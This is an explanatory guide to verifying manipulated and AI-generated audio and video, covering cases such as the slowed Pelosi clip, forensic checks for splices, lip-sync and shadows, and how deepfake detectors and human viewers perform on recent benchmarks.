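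Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that the general shapes in the enhanced image match the real frame. Either version correctly shows whether agents surrounded Pretti. But the enhanced image is misleading on the most important question, whether he was brandishing a gun, about which federal and local authorities disagreed. Some people thought it showed a gun in his hand. Thompson's *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (2026) refutes this with the original videos, in which another agent had already disarmed him.

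A few days later a Facebook page posted an "AI enhanced" video that supposedly showed Pretti's gun going off in an agent's hand. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) argues that the video should be labeled "AI-generated" because the software added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks that aren't in the original. This distinction is sensible because brightening a frame helps people see what the camera recorded, while adding a muzzle flash invents an event.

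### Satire and misleading originals

For satire, the answer depends on how people present the file, as it did for the Gosport reel. MediaReview's *SatireOrParodyContent* label covers video made and presented as political or humorous commentary. Copies that leave out that context are more likely to get a "missing context" rating. Under EU law, a satirical deepfake still needs a disclosure, but one that doesn't spoil the work, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

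Unaltered footage can also mislead. In 2003 police arrested a nanny, Claudia Muro, who then spent nearly two and a half years in prison. According to GIJN's *Guide du journaliste pour détecter les contenus générés par l’IA*, a surveillance camera with a low frame rate had made her movements look violent. Suppose a carer takes 0.6 seconds to lower a child onto a sofa. A camera at 30 frames a second records 18 stages of the movement, but one at 3 frames a second records about two, so the child seems to be thrown. Such a file is intact, but the claim people use it to support is wrong. A checker should look up the frame rate before judging how fast or rough a movement was.

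### The slowed Pelosi video

In May 2019 a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of a speech by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. She seemed to be slurring her words, and many commenters called her drunk. The clip had more than 2.3 million views within two days.

Harwell (2019), in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*, describes analyses by Washington Post journalists and outside researchers. They found that someone had slowed the video to about 75% of its original speed and apparently adjusted the pitch to keep her voice natural. If a recording of length $t$ plays at a fraction $r$ of its speed, then

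$$\text{new length} = \frac{t}{r}, \qquad \text{change in pitch} = 12\log_2 r \text{ semitones}$$

At $r = 0.75$, 60 seconds become 80, and the pitch falls by 4.98 semitones, or about five adjacent piano keys. A voice at 200 Hz would drop to 150 Hz, which many listeners would notice. Software can stretch speech without lowering its pitch by cutting the sound into short overlapping slices and spacing them out. Many video players do this automatically, so the correction takes no skill.

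FOX6's *Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' videos spread on social media* (2019) carries a CNN report that gives a different speed. In it, the forensics expert Hany Farid says the video was slowed "by almost 75%". Taken literally, that means about a quarter of the original speed, at which someone who normally says 150 words a minute would say fewer than 40. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (2019) compared the clip with the original and found that it was about 25% slower, with no change in pitch. That agrees with Harwell, so the video was slowed to about 75% of its original speed, not by 75%.

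The pictures contained evidence too. At 30 frames a second, a 60-second video has 1,800 frames. An editor who simply slows it to 80 seconds needs 2,400, so 600 of them, one in four, must be copies or blends of other frames. For *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, Valverde (2019) asked three specialists to examine the clip. Two found signs of stretching in the sound, and the third found duplicate frames whose number and placement were unlikely in an original. A bad connection can also repeat frames, but usually in irregular bursts. The specialists said it was harder to prove that someone had altered the clip on purpose, since streaming and encoding problems can also distort sound.

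A second slowed clip appeared a week later, and timing it was enough to reveal the change. According to *Manipulated Pelosi Video, Take 2* (2019), Pelosi takes 9 minutes 21 seconds in the clip to make remarks that took about seven minutes in the original, so the clip ran at about 75% of the original speed (420/561).

### Splices and the sound of a room

Without an original, an examiner has to look for traces of editing in the recording itself. The simplest edits remove or insert a stretch of sound and join the pieces, either end to end (a butt splice) or with a brief overlap (a cross-fade).

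Digital sound is a list of measurements, often 48,000 a second, and neighbouring values usually differ very little. To find butt splices, software subtracts each value $x_n$ from the next:

$$d_n = x_{n+1} - x_n$$

If the value jumps by 0.4 at a join, on a scale where the loudest possible sound reaches 1, the jump stands out in $d_n$ and may be audible as a click. DSU Digital Sound Design's *Splices and Edit Detection* shows how a 2-millisecond cross-fade conceals such a join. The cross-fade spreads the jump over 96 measurements, in steps of about 0.004, which are too small to stand out from the ordinary changes.

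Edits are harder to hide in the background sounds than in the speech. Under SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, the examiner first listens to the unprocessed recording several times, focusing on one feature at a time, such as the voices or changes in background noise. If the sound of a passing car stops halfway, that suggests a cut, as does a clock that ticks every second and then ticks after 0.6 seconds. However, the ticking stays regular if the editor removes a whole number of seconds.

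Echo can also reveal an edit. In a hall with hard walls, a word may take a second or more to die away. A cut can end that echo abruptly, or leave the echo of a word that is no longer there. Speech inserted from a quiet studio recording has less echo than the speech around it.

People also breathe and change pitch in patterns that follow their sentences. If someone cuts the library clip after "open", the mayor's pitch may not fall as it would at the end of a sentence, and there may be no pause for breath. These signs are reasons to look for a longer recording, but they are weak evidence alone, since people interrupt themselves and noise-reduction software can add breaths.

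Mains electricity sometimes leaves a faint hum in a recording, at 50 or 60 Hz depending on the country. DSU Digital Sound Design's *ENF Analysis and Metadata Consistency* explains that the hum's frequency fluctuates in the same way across a whole grid as operators balance supply and demand. An examiner can compare the hum with a log of the grid's frequency to estimate when someone made the recording. A cut also disrupts the hum. For example, removing 1.413 seconds at 50 Hz takes out 70.65 cycles, so the wave resumes about two-thirds of a cycle out of step. But many recordings contain no usable hum.

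A break in the sound doesn't prove that someone edited the file. SWGDE describes a sample case in which one party says a recording is continuous and the other says someone paused the device. The examiner finds a break 2.7 seconds in. The laboratory then makes test recordings on the same model of recorder, with and without a pause, and edits a copy of the disputed file in Adobe Audition. The disputed file matches the paused recording and lacks the traces that Audition leaves. Its time stamps show a session of 36 seconds with 32 seconds of pause. The examiner concludes that the file is consistent with an unedited original that contains a pause, which means it did not capture the whole conversation as claimed.

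### Replaced words and soundtracks

A forger can also replace only a few words of a genuine recording. *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (2025) divides the process into choosing the position, preparing the new segment and splicing it in. The new segment may be synthetic or real speech from elsewhere.

*Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026) introduces a test set of recordings in six languages, each with one to three short passages replaced by a voice clone. The fake parts make up 2 to 7% of each recording. In a 20-second statement, that would be 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, which is long enough to add the word "not". Detectors trained on fully synthetic speech rated these recordings as almost certainly real.

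According to *Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* (2026), cutting and pasting speech leaves acoustic traces that detectors can use, while newer neural editing tools generate a passage to fit its surroundings and leave subtler traces. These tools can also delete words, in which case there may be no synthetic word to find.

Replacing the whole soundtrack is easier. In October 2026, a "leaked video" of two FlyDubai pilots arguing spread on X. Lead Stories' *FAKE 'Leaked Video' Of FlyDubai Pilot Argument Is AI-Generated* (2026) found that the pictures were AI-generated but the sound came from a 2017 road-rage video. A voice test alone could have detected real human speech and made the hoax seem real. A checker should therefore examine the sound and pictures separately, then check whether they belong together.

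Timing can help show whether the sound has been altered. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so the bang of an explosion a kilometre away should arrive almost three seconds after the flash. If they coincide, someone may have added or moved the sound, or the explosion may have been much closer than it looked.

### Matching lips and speech

When a speaker's mouth is visible, the checker can play the video slowly and check the lips on sounds that require a distinctive shape. The lips close for "p", "b" and "m", and the lower lip touches the teeth for "f" and "v". If the lips stay open throughout "maybe", the words and the mouth probably don't belong together.

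A constant delay between sound and picture is usually not a sign of tampering, because recording and streaming equipment often puts the two slightly out of sync. A mismatch in one phrase is more suspicious if the lips fit the speech before and after it.

Software can do a similar comparison. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *DiMoDif*, ran a lip-reading model on the pictures and a speech-to-text model on the sound. They counted the edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, and divided by the combined length of the two:

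$$d = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of lip-read text} + \text{length of heard text}}$$

Suppose a speaker's lips form "we will close it" but the soundtrack has "we will open it". Turning one into the other takes five single-letter insertions or deletions, and the two texts have 31 characters in total, including spaces, so $d$ is 5/31, or 16%. In a 300-character speech, the same change gives a $d$ below 1%. Lip-reading errors can easily exceed that, since "pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost the same on the lips.

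Koutlis and Papadopoulos's results fit this pattern. Fakes scored higher than genuine videos on average, but the gap was much smaller in collections where forgers had changed only short passages. Their full system therefore compares the two streams frame by frame to find local mismatches, which is also the better approach for a person.

### Why sound alone is hard to settle

The Pelosi case was comparatively easy to check because C-SPAN had recorded the same speech. The checkers had to compare two versions, and anyone could repeat the comparison. A leaked phone call often has no second recording, and whoever made the only recording may have an interest in the dispute.

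A sound file also gives a checker less to work with than a video, because it has no street to match to a map, no shadows and no lips. The Nigerian investigator Silas Jonathan says "It is difficult to verify what you cannot see" (quoted in Chijioke, 2025, *Tips and tools for conducting forensic audio investigations*).

Wojciak and anlen call audio the most common and most challenging kind of AI manipulation. In the force's cases, poor quality, background noise and people talking over each other consistently lowered the confidence of detection tools' results. The tools were also less accurate in languages missing from their training data, such as Khmer and Libyan Arabic dialects. Experts who didn't speak the language had to rely on the tools' results, so they couldn't spot the errors.

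Playing a recording aloud and recording it again can hide splices, because the new recording's continuous room noise and echo can cover the breaks they left in the old one. The new recording may contain traces of two rooms or two mains hums, but traces of two rooms don't prove re-recording, since a phone call may also contain them. If the holder won't provide the original file, the only honest result is often "inconclusive", one of the three outcomes SWGDE allows, along with "consistent with an original" and "inconsistent with an original".

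### Cuts, repeated frames and speed

Most published video has cuts, so an obvious cut proves little, but a hidden one is more suspicious. A checker can look for hidden cuts by stepping through the frames and watching for small jumps in people's positions, shadows or the level of a drink. A cut to the audience can hide such a jump, in which case the edit may be easier to detect in the sound.

Someone can hide an event by repeating frames, for example by copying ten seconds of an empty corridor over the ten seconds in which a thief walked through it. Because camera noise varies from frame to frame, two stretches of original footage are almost never identical, even if nothing moves. An examiner can therefore look for matches by comparing frames numerically. A match is weaker evidence after heavy compression, which removes noise and may reuse parts of earlier frames.

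An altered stretch in the middle of genuine footage is a harder case. Umur and Güşlü (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, argue that existing test collections don't represent it well. One of the methods they tested converts each frame into a list of numbers and looks for sudden drops in similarity between neighbouring frames. A drop might mark the start of an insertion, but it might also come from an ordinary cut or a fast camera movement. They conclude that the threshold for a suspicious drop has to adapt to the content.

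When there is no original to time, gravity can reveal a change of speed. An object that falls a height $h$ from rest takes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. A phone dropped from 1.25 metres lands after 0.50 seconds, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second. In a video slowed to 75%, it takes 20 frames. The checker needs a fair estimate of the height, and the object has to be heavy enough for air resistance not to matter.

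### Light, perspective and vanishing objects

Shadows can expose an added object. If the sun or a single lamp lights a scene, a straight line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads towards the light. In a picture, these lines should meet at one point, often outside the frame, or run parallel. If the lines for three people meet at one point and the line for a fourth misses it by a wide margin, the fourth person may come from another picture. Drawing the lines is safer than judging by eye, because genuine shadows can point in surprisingly different directions.

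Perspective allows a similar test. The parallel edges of a straight road converge towards one point in the picture, and so should the edges of a van parked along it. The edges of a van pasted in from another photograph will often converge somewhere else. Both tests can go wrong if the lens bends straight lines, and shadows are also confusing when there are several lamps.

Objects should also persist. A hat that passes behind a pillar should come out the same colour on the other side. In November 2026 a video showed a scarred veteran saluting at a Veterans Day parade. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (2026) found drumsticks that disappeared and medals that merged into his uniform, and five detection tools rated the video very likely to be AI-generated. The drumsticks are probably the better clue. Compression can smear a medal into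 cloth, and motion blur can hide a fast drumstick for a frame or two, but it would not easily explain sticks that stay missing.

SWGDE cautions that an inconsistency in lighting, shadows or physics may or may not mean that someone tampered with the video. The checker has to consider how often unaltered video, shot in the same conditions and compressed in the same way, would show the same inconsistency.

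### Why small edits are hard to find

A 60-by-20-pixel number plate covers less than 0.06% of a high-definition frame. If someone changes one digit, the place, people and movements still match every other recording of the event. Shrinking the video to 720 lines leaves the plate 40 pixels wide and removes much of the fine detail an examiner would compare.

AI models can miss much larger changes even when they have the original, as with the hammer in the home-repair video. Yu and colleagues give another example, in which the forger altered a video of a stage performance by replacing a section of a black skirt with a white one and changing the drawings on a dress.

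Software that looks for traces of AI generation works better when the altered area is large. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained on wholly synthetic images. Those trained on images from many generators reliably detected medium and large edits, but their ability carried over only partly to local editing in general. Wojciak and anlen call small alterations exceptionally difficult to detect and describe two cases, one showing Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development and the other showing Ukrainian children holding signs linked to the Azov military unit.

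The best check is to compare the video with a second recording of the same moment. If there isn't one, a checker can examine the disputed object in every frame, because a forger who changes a sign has to keep the change consistent as the angle and light vary. The checker can also look at reflections, since the forger may have changed the sign but not its reflection in the shop window opposite.

### Clues that newer generators have weakened

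People in early deepfakes often blinked too little, and early AI-generated people often had extra fingers. Flickering light, stiff gestures and badly synchronised speech were also useful clues. Wojciak and anlen describe a 2025 video of an invented news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador. The video had consistent lighting, believable gestures and intricate camera movements. By then, generators could produce longer, more coherent scenes with synchronised motion and speech.

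Fake videos can still contain mistakes. On 30 November 2026, Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) rated a clip fake because its St George's crosses were drawn wrongly and its sound had glitches. The main change is in what a checker can infer when a clip has no such mistakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of fakes used to contain an obvious visual error, that 10% do now, and that 1% of genuine clips seem to contain one. Finding an error used to multiply the odds that a clip was fake by 70 and now multiplies them by 10, which is still strong evidence. Finding no error used to divide the odds by 3.3 and now divides them by only 1.1, so a checker who studies a clip closely and sees nothing wrong learns almost nothing about whether it is fake.

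## Synthetic footage: how detectors work and how well they do

A fake video can now look real even on close inspection, so fact-checkers often run clips through a detector, software that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic or altered. The score's reliability depends on the examples the detector was trained on and on how common fakes are among the clips people give it.

### How developers train a detector

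Most detectors are neural networks that developers train on two collections of clips, one genuine and one synthetic. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The software takes a few frames from a clip, often between 8 and 32, and scales or crops them to a fixed size.
2. The network converts the frames into a list of numbers, and the list into a score $p$ between 0 and 1.
3. The software compares $p$ with the right answer $y$, which is 1 for synthetic clips and 0 for genuine ones, and calculates a penalty.
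4. It adjusts the network slightly so that the same clip would cost less next time.

The usual penalty is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

A genuine clip costs 0.11 if its score is 0.1 and 2.30 if its score is 0.9, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Nobody tells the network what to look for, so it will use any difference between the two collections that lowers the penalty, even one unrelated to AI generation. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an example in Skyra, a detector built on a model that handles both pictures and text and receives 16 frames with time stamps. One version of Skyra flagged 33.8% of a generator's clips when their lengths varied, but 96.4% when they all lasted about five seconds, although the prompts and opening frames were the same. It probably learned this from a collection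 released by Skyra's developers, in which a length of exactly five seconds correlates with the label.

Liang and colleagues then replaced the time stamps with frame numbers without changing the pictures. The gap between five-second clips and other clips fell from 48.6 percentage points to 1.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on fakes and on genuine clips, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

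### Traces that detectors use

Many video generators first produce a small, compressed version of a clip, which a decoder then expands to full size. The expansion can leave faint patterns that repeat every few pixels. To bring them out, software subtracts a cleaned-up copy $D(x)$ of each frame $x$ from the frame itself:

$$r = x - D(x)$$

Most of the scene disappears, leaving noise and fine texture. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly $r$ repeats at each spacing, so a pattern that recurs every eight pixels produces a peak even if it isn't visible in the picture. *SpecSem-Net* (2026) combines frequency traces like these with features that describe what the picture shows.

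A generated clip can look right in every frame while the changes between frames look wrong. D3 measures how much each frame differs from the one before it, and then how much those differences vary. Unusually smooth changes might mean that the clip was generated, but they might also mean that the camera was on a tripod. In tests by Liu and colleagues, D3 flagged 44% of genuine clips. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) looks for traces that the generator's decoder leaves over time.

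Detectors that use sound can also check whether lip movements match the speech. The main detector tests described below remove the sound, so they don't measure how well this works. Reading a watermark that a generator embedded is a separate technique.

People can also use general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Gemini as detectors, by showing them a few frames and asking whether they look generated. They may detect a misspelt shop sign, or identify a politician who had died before the supposed date, without finding any trace of the generator.

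### From a score to a yes or no

Many detectors score single frames, so the scores must be combined to judge a whole video. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) took ten frames from each video. If any frame scored above 0.5, they averaged only the scores above 0.5. Otherwise, they averaged all ten. Under this rule, a video with nine frames at 0.1 and one at 0.6 gets 0.6 and counts as fake. A plain average would be 0.15, and the video would pass as real.

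The rule helps catch a short generated shot inside real footage, but it also gives a genuine video ten chances to be wrongly flagged. If each genuine frame had an independent 10% chance of scoring above 0.5, 65% of genuine videos would be flagged ($1-0.9^{10}$). The true figure would be lower because frames from one video resemble each other, but EVID-Bench had a similar problem when one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video.

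A threshold then turns the video's score into a yes or no. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, while a threshold of 0.95 flags 50% of fakes and 1% of genuine clips. The higher threshold misses many more fakes, but it raises the likelihood ratio of a flag (how many times as likely a fake is to be flagged as a genuine clip) from 9 to 50. A newsroom that will investigate every flagged clip may prefer the low threshold, while a platform that labels clips automatically needs a higher one.

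Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold its maker chose, and the person using it rarely has enough clips of known origin to choose a better one.

### How rare fakes change what a flag means

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 clips. It flags 90% of the synthetic ones (90% sensitivity) and passes 90% of the genuine ones (90% specificity).

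| | 5% are synthetic | 50% are synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic clips | 50 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 45 | 450 |
| Missed fakes | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine clips | 950 | 500 |
| False alarms | 95 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is synthetic | 45/140 = 32% | 450/500 = 90% |

The detector correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 clips in each column. But in the first column, two out of three flags are false, because there are so many genuine clips for it to get wrong. A feed of ordinary uploads probably resembles the first column. A fact-checker's inbox is closer to the second, because people send in clips they already suspect, so a flag there deserves more trust.

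The percentage that a detector displays needs the same correction. Suppose that a developer trained a detector on equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, and that nine in ten of the clips it scored at 0.9 were fake. The odds that a clip with that score is fake are then 9 to 1. If only 5% of the clips being checked are synthetic, the odds fall to $9 \times 5/95 = 0.47$, and the probability is again 32%, not 90%. Even the 32% figure assumes that the new clips resemble the training clips.

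Running a second detector helps less than people expect. Two flags from detectors with these error rates would have a combined likelihood ratio of $9 \times 9 = 81$ if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. But if both were trained on the same clips and react to the same blur, the second flag may add almost nothing.

### Unfamiliar generators, languages and copies

A detector works well as long as real and fake clips differ in the same way as those it was trained on. A new generator may have a different decoder, which leaves different or fainter traces. Lin and colleagues found that the frequency patterns of fakes from social media differed substantially from those of laboratory fakes. The genuine pictures also differed between the two sources, so neither the real nor the fake pictures on social media match what a laboratory detector was trained on.

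Voice detectors have the same problem with languages. A detector trained mostly on English may mistake ordinary features of another language for signs of synthesis, or miss real signs. In Cambodia, a leaked recording supposedly caught a former prime minister ordering an assassination. According to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer. Detection models also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, because radio speech occupies a different frequency range from the speech they were trained on.

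Compression weakens the traces that detectors look for. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of reposting on clips, the average share of fakes flagged across five set-ups of vision-language detectors fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The detectors labelled nearly everything real rather than inconclusive, so a user could easily mistake a failure to detect a fake for evidence that the clip is real. When Lin and colleagues further compressed, blurred or rotated their material, most detectors' results barely changed, probably because the files had already been through social media.

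### Political videos from social media

*Fit for Purpose?* tests detectors on material that people posted online. Lin and colleagues took 173 videos and 232 images from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects mostly American political fakes and genuine items that people have called fake. The items date from 2018 to September 2025. Ten professional annotators labelled each item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then rechecked the doubtful cases against fact-checks and other evidence. Most of the videos were under a minute long and had a resolution below 720p.

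Three commercial tools accepted video. In September 2025 all three were less accurate than a rule that calls everything fake. That rule does well here only because most of the videos were fake, so accuracy is a poor guide to what a flag from each tool is worth. The table below works back from the published rates to the number of videos behind them. (The text of the study gives 146 fake and 27 genuine videos, but its results fit 141 and 32.)

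| | Accuracy | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling everything fake | 81.5% | 141 of 141 | 32 of 32 | 1.0 |
| AI or Not | 75.1% | 117 of 141 | 19 of 32 | 1.4 |
| Hive Moderation | 44.5% | 48 of 141 | 3 of 32 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 68.8% | 89 of 141 | 2 of 32 | 10 |

Hive Moderation is the least accurate of the three tools, but its flag is better evidence that a video is fake than a flag from AI or Not. In Lin and colleagues' figures, Hive passed two thirds of the fakes as real, although they describe it as prone to the opposite error, calling real videos fake. The third tool, Incode, looks for faces and rejected some of the videos.

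GPT-5's strong result rests on only two errors among 32 genuine videos. With one error the ratio would have been 20, and with five it would have been 4. GPT-5 may also have identified some fakes because they were well known or showed implausible scenes, and those cues would help less with an unknown clip of a flood.

The twelve academic detectors seem to have flagged almost everything as fake. The one with the best AUC, 73.7%, flagged about 126 of the 132 fakes it could process, but also about 25 of the 28 genuine videos. The rule for combining frames probably contributed to this. Of three detectors from a US government research programme, one missed every fake, unsurprisingly, since it was built to find images from an older type of generator.

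The test is somewhat unfair to all the detectors because it counts memes and simple edits made without AI as fake. But a person who uploads a suspicious clip doesn't know whether it was made with AI, so the results are still a reasonable guide to what that person can expect.

### Tests on current generators

Liang and colleagues built a harder test, RA-Bench, from footage of wars, disasters and other public events. It has 1,830 genuine clips and 16,056 generated ones. To make the fakes, they gave nine video generators the first frame of a genuine clip and a description of what happened in it. Each fake therefore starts from a real picture, and someone could fake disaster footage from a news photo in the same way.

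Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% in earlier tests. Six of those figures come from the collection described in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), which has over 440,000 videos from 31 generators. On RA-Bench, the seven detectors' average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. UnivFD, for example, dropped from 89.9% in the earlier test to about 40% on RA-Bench.

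At a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine clips, the seven detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes. If 50 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, a detector that catches 6% of fakes at that threshold would correctly flag 3 clips and wrongly flag about 48. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairings, fakes tended to score lower than genuine clips. One possible reason is that real crisis footage is often shaky, dark and degraded by compression, and detectors may have learned to treat these qualities as signs of AI.

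No detector was best on every generator, so a checker can't pick a tool from a ranking without knowing which generator made the clip. Checkers usually don't know this when a clip is suspicious.

General-purpose models did only a little better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of about 63%. GPT-5.5 flagged between 2.9% and 4.4% of the fakes and passed over 99% of the genuine clips, so a flag is some evidence that a clip is fake, but a pass is almost no evidence that it is genuine. A small version of Qwen flagged 19.7% of the fakes with one question format and 97.8% with another.

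*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Of these clips, 271 were genuine and 2,420 came from seven recent generators. The detectors had AUCs of 75.6% to 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only 44.0% to 69.7% on these clips. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, so the drop shows how badly old training carries over, but it is not evidence that newer training would fail.

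### A benchmark with few clips from many generators

*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, taken by Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS. They aimed to collect a few samples from as many generators as possible, because a detector can do well on thousands of clips from one generator and fail on clips from another. The first release, in July 2025, had 40,000 synthetic voice clips, 10,750 images and 270 silent videos, ten from each video generator.

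Testing a detector on ten clips can reveal a complete failure but is not enough to measure its success rate. A detector that catches eight of ten could plausibly have a true rate from about 45% to 97%. Because the clips are all generated, the test also can't show how often the detector flags genuine footage.

The benchmark has a separate set of real cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Experts labelled each case "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" or "inconsistent". They used "inconsistent" for files that were too poor or too unfamiliar for a conclusion. This label is useful because a confident answer on such a file is a reason to distrust the tool that gave it. But "likely-authentic" means only that experts found no evidence of AI, so these labels are less certain than those on clips the researchers generated themselves.

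Roca and colleagues published the collection without detector scores. They forbid developers to train on it but can't stop them, so they advise buyers against using the collection to compare commercial detectors.

### How well people do unaided

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half genuine and half from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The viewers were right 62.5% of the time. They had very little bias towards either answer, so a judgement of "AI" was about 1.7 times as likely for a generated clip as for a genuine one (the likelihood ratio).

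The viewers judged their own ability fairly well. Before the test they expected to get 62% right on average, and their average certainty in each answer was 64%. They were less accurate about how they compared with other people, ranking themselves almost 13 percentile points too high. Those whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share the clips and more inclined to call them human-made. This correlation doesn't show that lowering people's confidence would make them share less.

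In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge 18 genuine and 18 generated clips. Participants recognised 79% of the clips generated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. The tests used three generators, so the gap may reflect differences between the generators as much as the use of an image or text. Participants often mistook genuine nature scenes for AI-generated ones.

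In Liang and colleagues' test, 20 reviewers spotted 75.8% of the clips from the easiest generator and 40.7% of those from the hardest, Seedance 2.0. They also mistook 22.8% of the genuine clips for generated ones. For 633 of the fakes, all five of their reviewers thought the clip was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only about a third of those 633, so asking a model is least useful for the clips that people find hardest to detect.

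| Test | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips from text | 43% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips from an image | 79% | 36% | 2.2 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | at most 24.0% | at least 2.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 22.8% | 2.6 |

The claim in the full title of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is too strong. Viewers called 52.6% of the fake clips fake but at most a quarter of the genuine ones, whereas tossing a coin would flag about half of each. Their judgement therefore contained some information, though not much. If viewers call fake clips fake 2.6 times as often as genuine ones, a verdict of "fake" raises the probability that a clip is fake from 10% to 22%.

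All four tests removed captions, accounts and comments, and at least three also removed the sound. People outside a laboratory have those clues and can look things up, but they scroll past most clips without wondering whether the footage is real.

### A Tehran strike filmed from a monitor

The June 2025 clip of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran was hard to test because someone had filmed it from a monitor. Filming a screen creates a new video file, with metadata that describes the second recording and noise from the second camera. If a monitor 1,920 pixels wide fills 1,024 pixels of the new picture, each new pixel blends the width of nearly two old ones, so texture at the scale of single pixels disappears. The monitor's pixel grid can also add ripples to the picture.

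Filming a CCTV monitor with a phone also changes the timing of the frames. If the CCTV camera recorded 15 frames a second and the phone records 30, most of the original frames appear twice, which motion-analysis software could flag as tampering. A detector may also correctly find that a camera recorded the file, but that doesn't establish whether the explosion on the monitor was real or generated.

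Wojciak and anlen point to a second problem, that many detectors only analyse faces. These detectors find a face, crop the picture around it and discard the rest. If footage of an explosion shows no faces, the detector at best rejects the file, as Incode does. At worst it reports that it found no manipulation, and someone takes that to mean the footage is real. If a bystander is visible, the detector may score a face only a few pixels wide without examining the fire next to it.

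Detectors that analyse the whole frame avoid this problem, but those tested on RA-Bench, which consists largely of such scenes, also did badly. It is better to look for the original CCTV recording, another camera's view or damage on the ground. CCTV footage exists for some strikes. The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) describes CCTV of two strikes on Tehran's Tajrish Square on 15 June, which Iranian state television aired in July. Wojciak and anlen don't report what the experts concluded about the Borhan Street clip.

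Poor quality doesn't show whether a video is real or generated. Deutsche Welle's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025) notes that a video supposedly showing an explosion at the entrance to Tehran's Evin prison seemed plausible because it resembled surveillance footage. Real and generated clips can also circulate together, in which case a single score for the whole set would be wrong about some of them. When Full Fact asked two experts about a set of alleged CCTV clips of Israeli attacks, both thought that one was probably real and suspected AI in others. The camera goes dark after the blast in the probably real clip but keeps recording in the suspected fakes.

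### The six TRIED criteria

WITNESS drew on cases like these for TRIED, its checklist for judging detection tools. anlen and Wojciak organise it under six criteria:

1. **Real-world conditions.** The tool copes with compressed, noisy and unfamiliar files, and its developers tested it on such files before release.
2. **Transparency and explanation.** It tells users what it can analyse, where in a file it found signs of manipulation and when its result may be unreliable.
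3. **Access.** The people who need it can afford it, and can use it in their own language and with their own level of technical skill.
4. **Fairness.** It works equally well for different groups of people, or its developers say where it doesn't.
5. **Durability.** Someone keeps updating it as generators change.
6. **Fit with other verification.** Its results add to an investigation and don't pose as the final answer.

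The benchmarks above mostly address the first criterion and, to some extent, the fifth. The others matter just as much to a newsroom. In Mexico, public tools gave conflicting answers about two versions of a picture that supposedly showed President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. More advanced tools resolved the conflict, but few journalists have access to them. In Ghana, tests on a suspected deepfake of a politician gave uncertain results, partly because of compression and partly because of his darker skin, anlen reports.

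Another Ghanaian case illustrates the sixth criterion. A vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. anlen and Wojciak report that experts confirmed the video was authentic. The most persuasive evidence was in the scene, which included a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, and which several cameras had recorded from different angles.

The criteria can conflict. Explaining in detail how a tool reaches its results helps fact-checkers, but it also helps people who want to evade the tool. anlen and Wojciak acknowledge this and suggest weighing the two case by case. That is reasonable, but it means two careful reviewers could rate the same tool differently.

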